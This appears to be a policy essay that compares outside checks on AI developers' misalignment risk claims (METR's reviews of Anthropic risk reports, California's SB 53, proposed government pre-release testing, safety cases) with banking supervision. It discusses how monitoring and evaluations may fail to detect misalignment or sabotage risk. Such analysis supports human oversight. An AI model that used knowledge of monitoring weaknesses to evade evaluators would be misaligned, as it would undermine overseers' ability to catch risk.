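Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

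They could not tell whether the report fairly summarized what Anthropic knew. Similarly, someone who reads only a bank's description of its model for predicting loan defaults can find gaps in the reasoning, but won't notice that the bank left a group of bad loans out of the data.

Their main reason for agreeing is also hard to check. In June, METR (2026) had tested Mythos 5, one of the models in the Risk Report, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but the tasks were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought, partly because of extra evidence from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

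Outside reviewers have sometimes had more information. METR (2026) received the unredacted report and other material for its March review of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed the original report and a revised version, and explained how its two reviews differed.

### Bank supervisors without the powers

Anthropic changed the terms in October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now work inside the company, which can't veto their conclusions. It can still redact confidential details, as it did in November. Anthropic also wants evaluators to own no shares in the company they assess.

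Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants would normally have to step aside from an audit if they had lived with or dated the people under audit.

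Gyges wrote this in September. METR's October review bluntly criticized Anthropic's methods, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to the company. The objection about authority is stronger. German supervisors could keep a bank from using its own model until they were satisfied, and even they missed a large bias. METR can publish its criticism, but it can't stop a model's release. By the standard of the 2011 banking guidance, METR clearly has the skill to challenge Anthropic, but its influence depends on how much the company cares about public criticism.

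Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees a more basic problem. Auditors check specific claims using agreed methods, but AI companies don't make standardized claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. For example, a developer that calls severe misalignment "very unlikely" hasn't given a number that anyone could check. More access would help METR find evidence that Anthropic left out, but it would not solve this problem.

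### Checking companies' claims under SB 53

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose what they do. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains how government bodies could check those disclosures. According to the report, the law's main purpose is to produce evidence for better rules later, which avoids both locking in bad rules too early and waiting until something goes wrong. The report also recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure companies report enough about serious incidents.

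Behn and colleagues could do their study only because every German bank had to report its estimates to the same register. A similar record of AI test results and incidents would give outsiders data they now lack, and would let a regulator look for patterns that no single company's report reveals.

It would do little about each company's freedom to choose its own measure. The German estimates were comparable because every bank estimated the same thing, the chance of default within a year. Under SB 53, each company writes the framework that the state then holds it to, and this framework can be narrower than the company's full policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses only the relevant parts of its main safety policy, which also covers internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a complaint by the advocate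 Nathan Calvin that Anthropic also wrote a weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. The state could confirm that a company had followed such a document exactly and still learn little about the danger from its most capable internal models.

Verification also needs independent people, and there aren't many. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports under SB 53. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't discredit the report, but they could make it hard to hold verifiers to the independence standards that accountants must meet.

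### Government tests before release

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) goes further, proposing that governments test the most advanced models before release and that the law make this mandatory. Companies and qualified third parties would continue to run their own tests, with more outside scrutiny as the risk increased. Governments would also have legal authority, established in advance, to impose conditions or limits.

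This would address the central failure in the banking studies, which is that the firm producing the estimate benefits from a low one. A government score would give everyone something to compare with the developer's own, much like an outside agency's rating of a German company. As with the audits suggested earlier, a developer with a much lower score would have to explain the difference, but before release, when the explanation could still affect the decision.

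A shortage of skilled staff would still be a problem. German supervisors had so many models to approve that some banks had to wait, and AI developers would probably object to similar delays. If a government rushed its tests, the results would be weaker, and a low score could give false reassurance. Microsoft suggests that governments build on existing industry practices and involve industry experts from the start, while keeping authority over the requirements. That would speed up testing, but it would also give companies influence over the tests their own models had to pass.

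A test before release can also come too late for a model that its developer already uses internally. Microsoft partly addresses this with separate limits on AI systems that do AI research on their own. The company has a commercial interest in how governments set such limits, since it sells AI models and computing power. A rule that applied only to the few most advanced models would also burden some of its competitors more than others.

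### Making the argument explicit

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed documents that would be due earlier, before a developer continued any large training run that uses reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for successful actions. Ideally, OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where failures can kill people, such as nuclear power, already use them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, because each new level of ability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

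A safety case could include information that a single score leaves out. A German bank reported 0.3% and did not have to mention a loan officer's worry about the borrower's management. A developer writing a safety case would have to state that its model scored below the threshold, explain why it believed the model was trying, and describe what would happen if that belief were wrong. Critics could then challenge a particular step, as METR did when it questioned whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

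Writing out the steps can also show how fragile a conclusion is. If an argument depends on eight independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all eight are true is only 66%. A reader who found every claim convincing might not notice this. Real claims are rarely independent, and some may back each other up, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A good safety case would show how the claims fit together.

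A safety case would not remove the developer's incentive to reach a favorable answer. The German banks also had to document their models and convince a supervisor, and their estimates still drifted in the direction that saved capital. A long argument leaves even more room for small, favorable choices than a model of default risk does, and two developers' safety cases would be harder to compare than two banks' estimates for the same borrower. The value of a safety case would therefore depend heavily on who could reject it. If only the developer's executives could, writing one would improve their reasoning but leave the decision with people who stand to gain from approval. An outside authority could demand more evidence or stop the training run, but it would need its own test results to know whether the developer had left something out.
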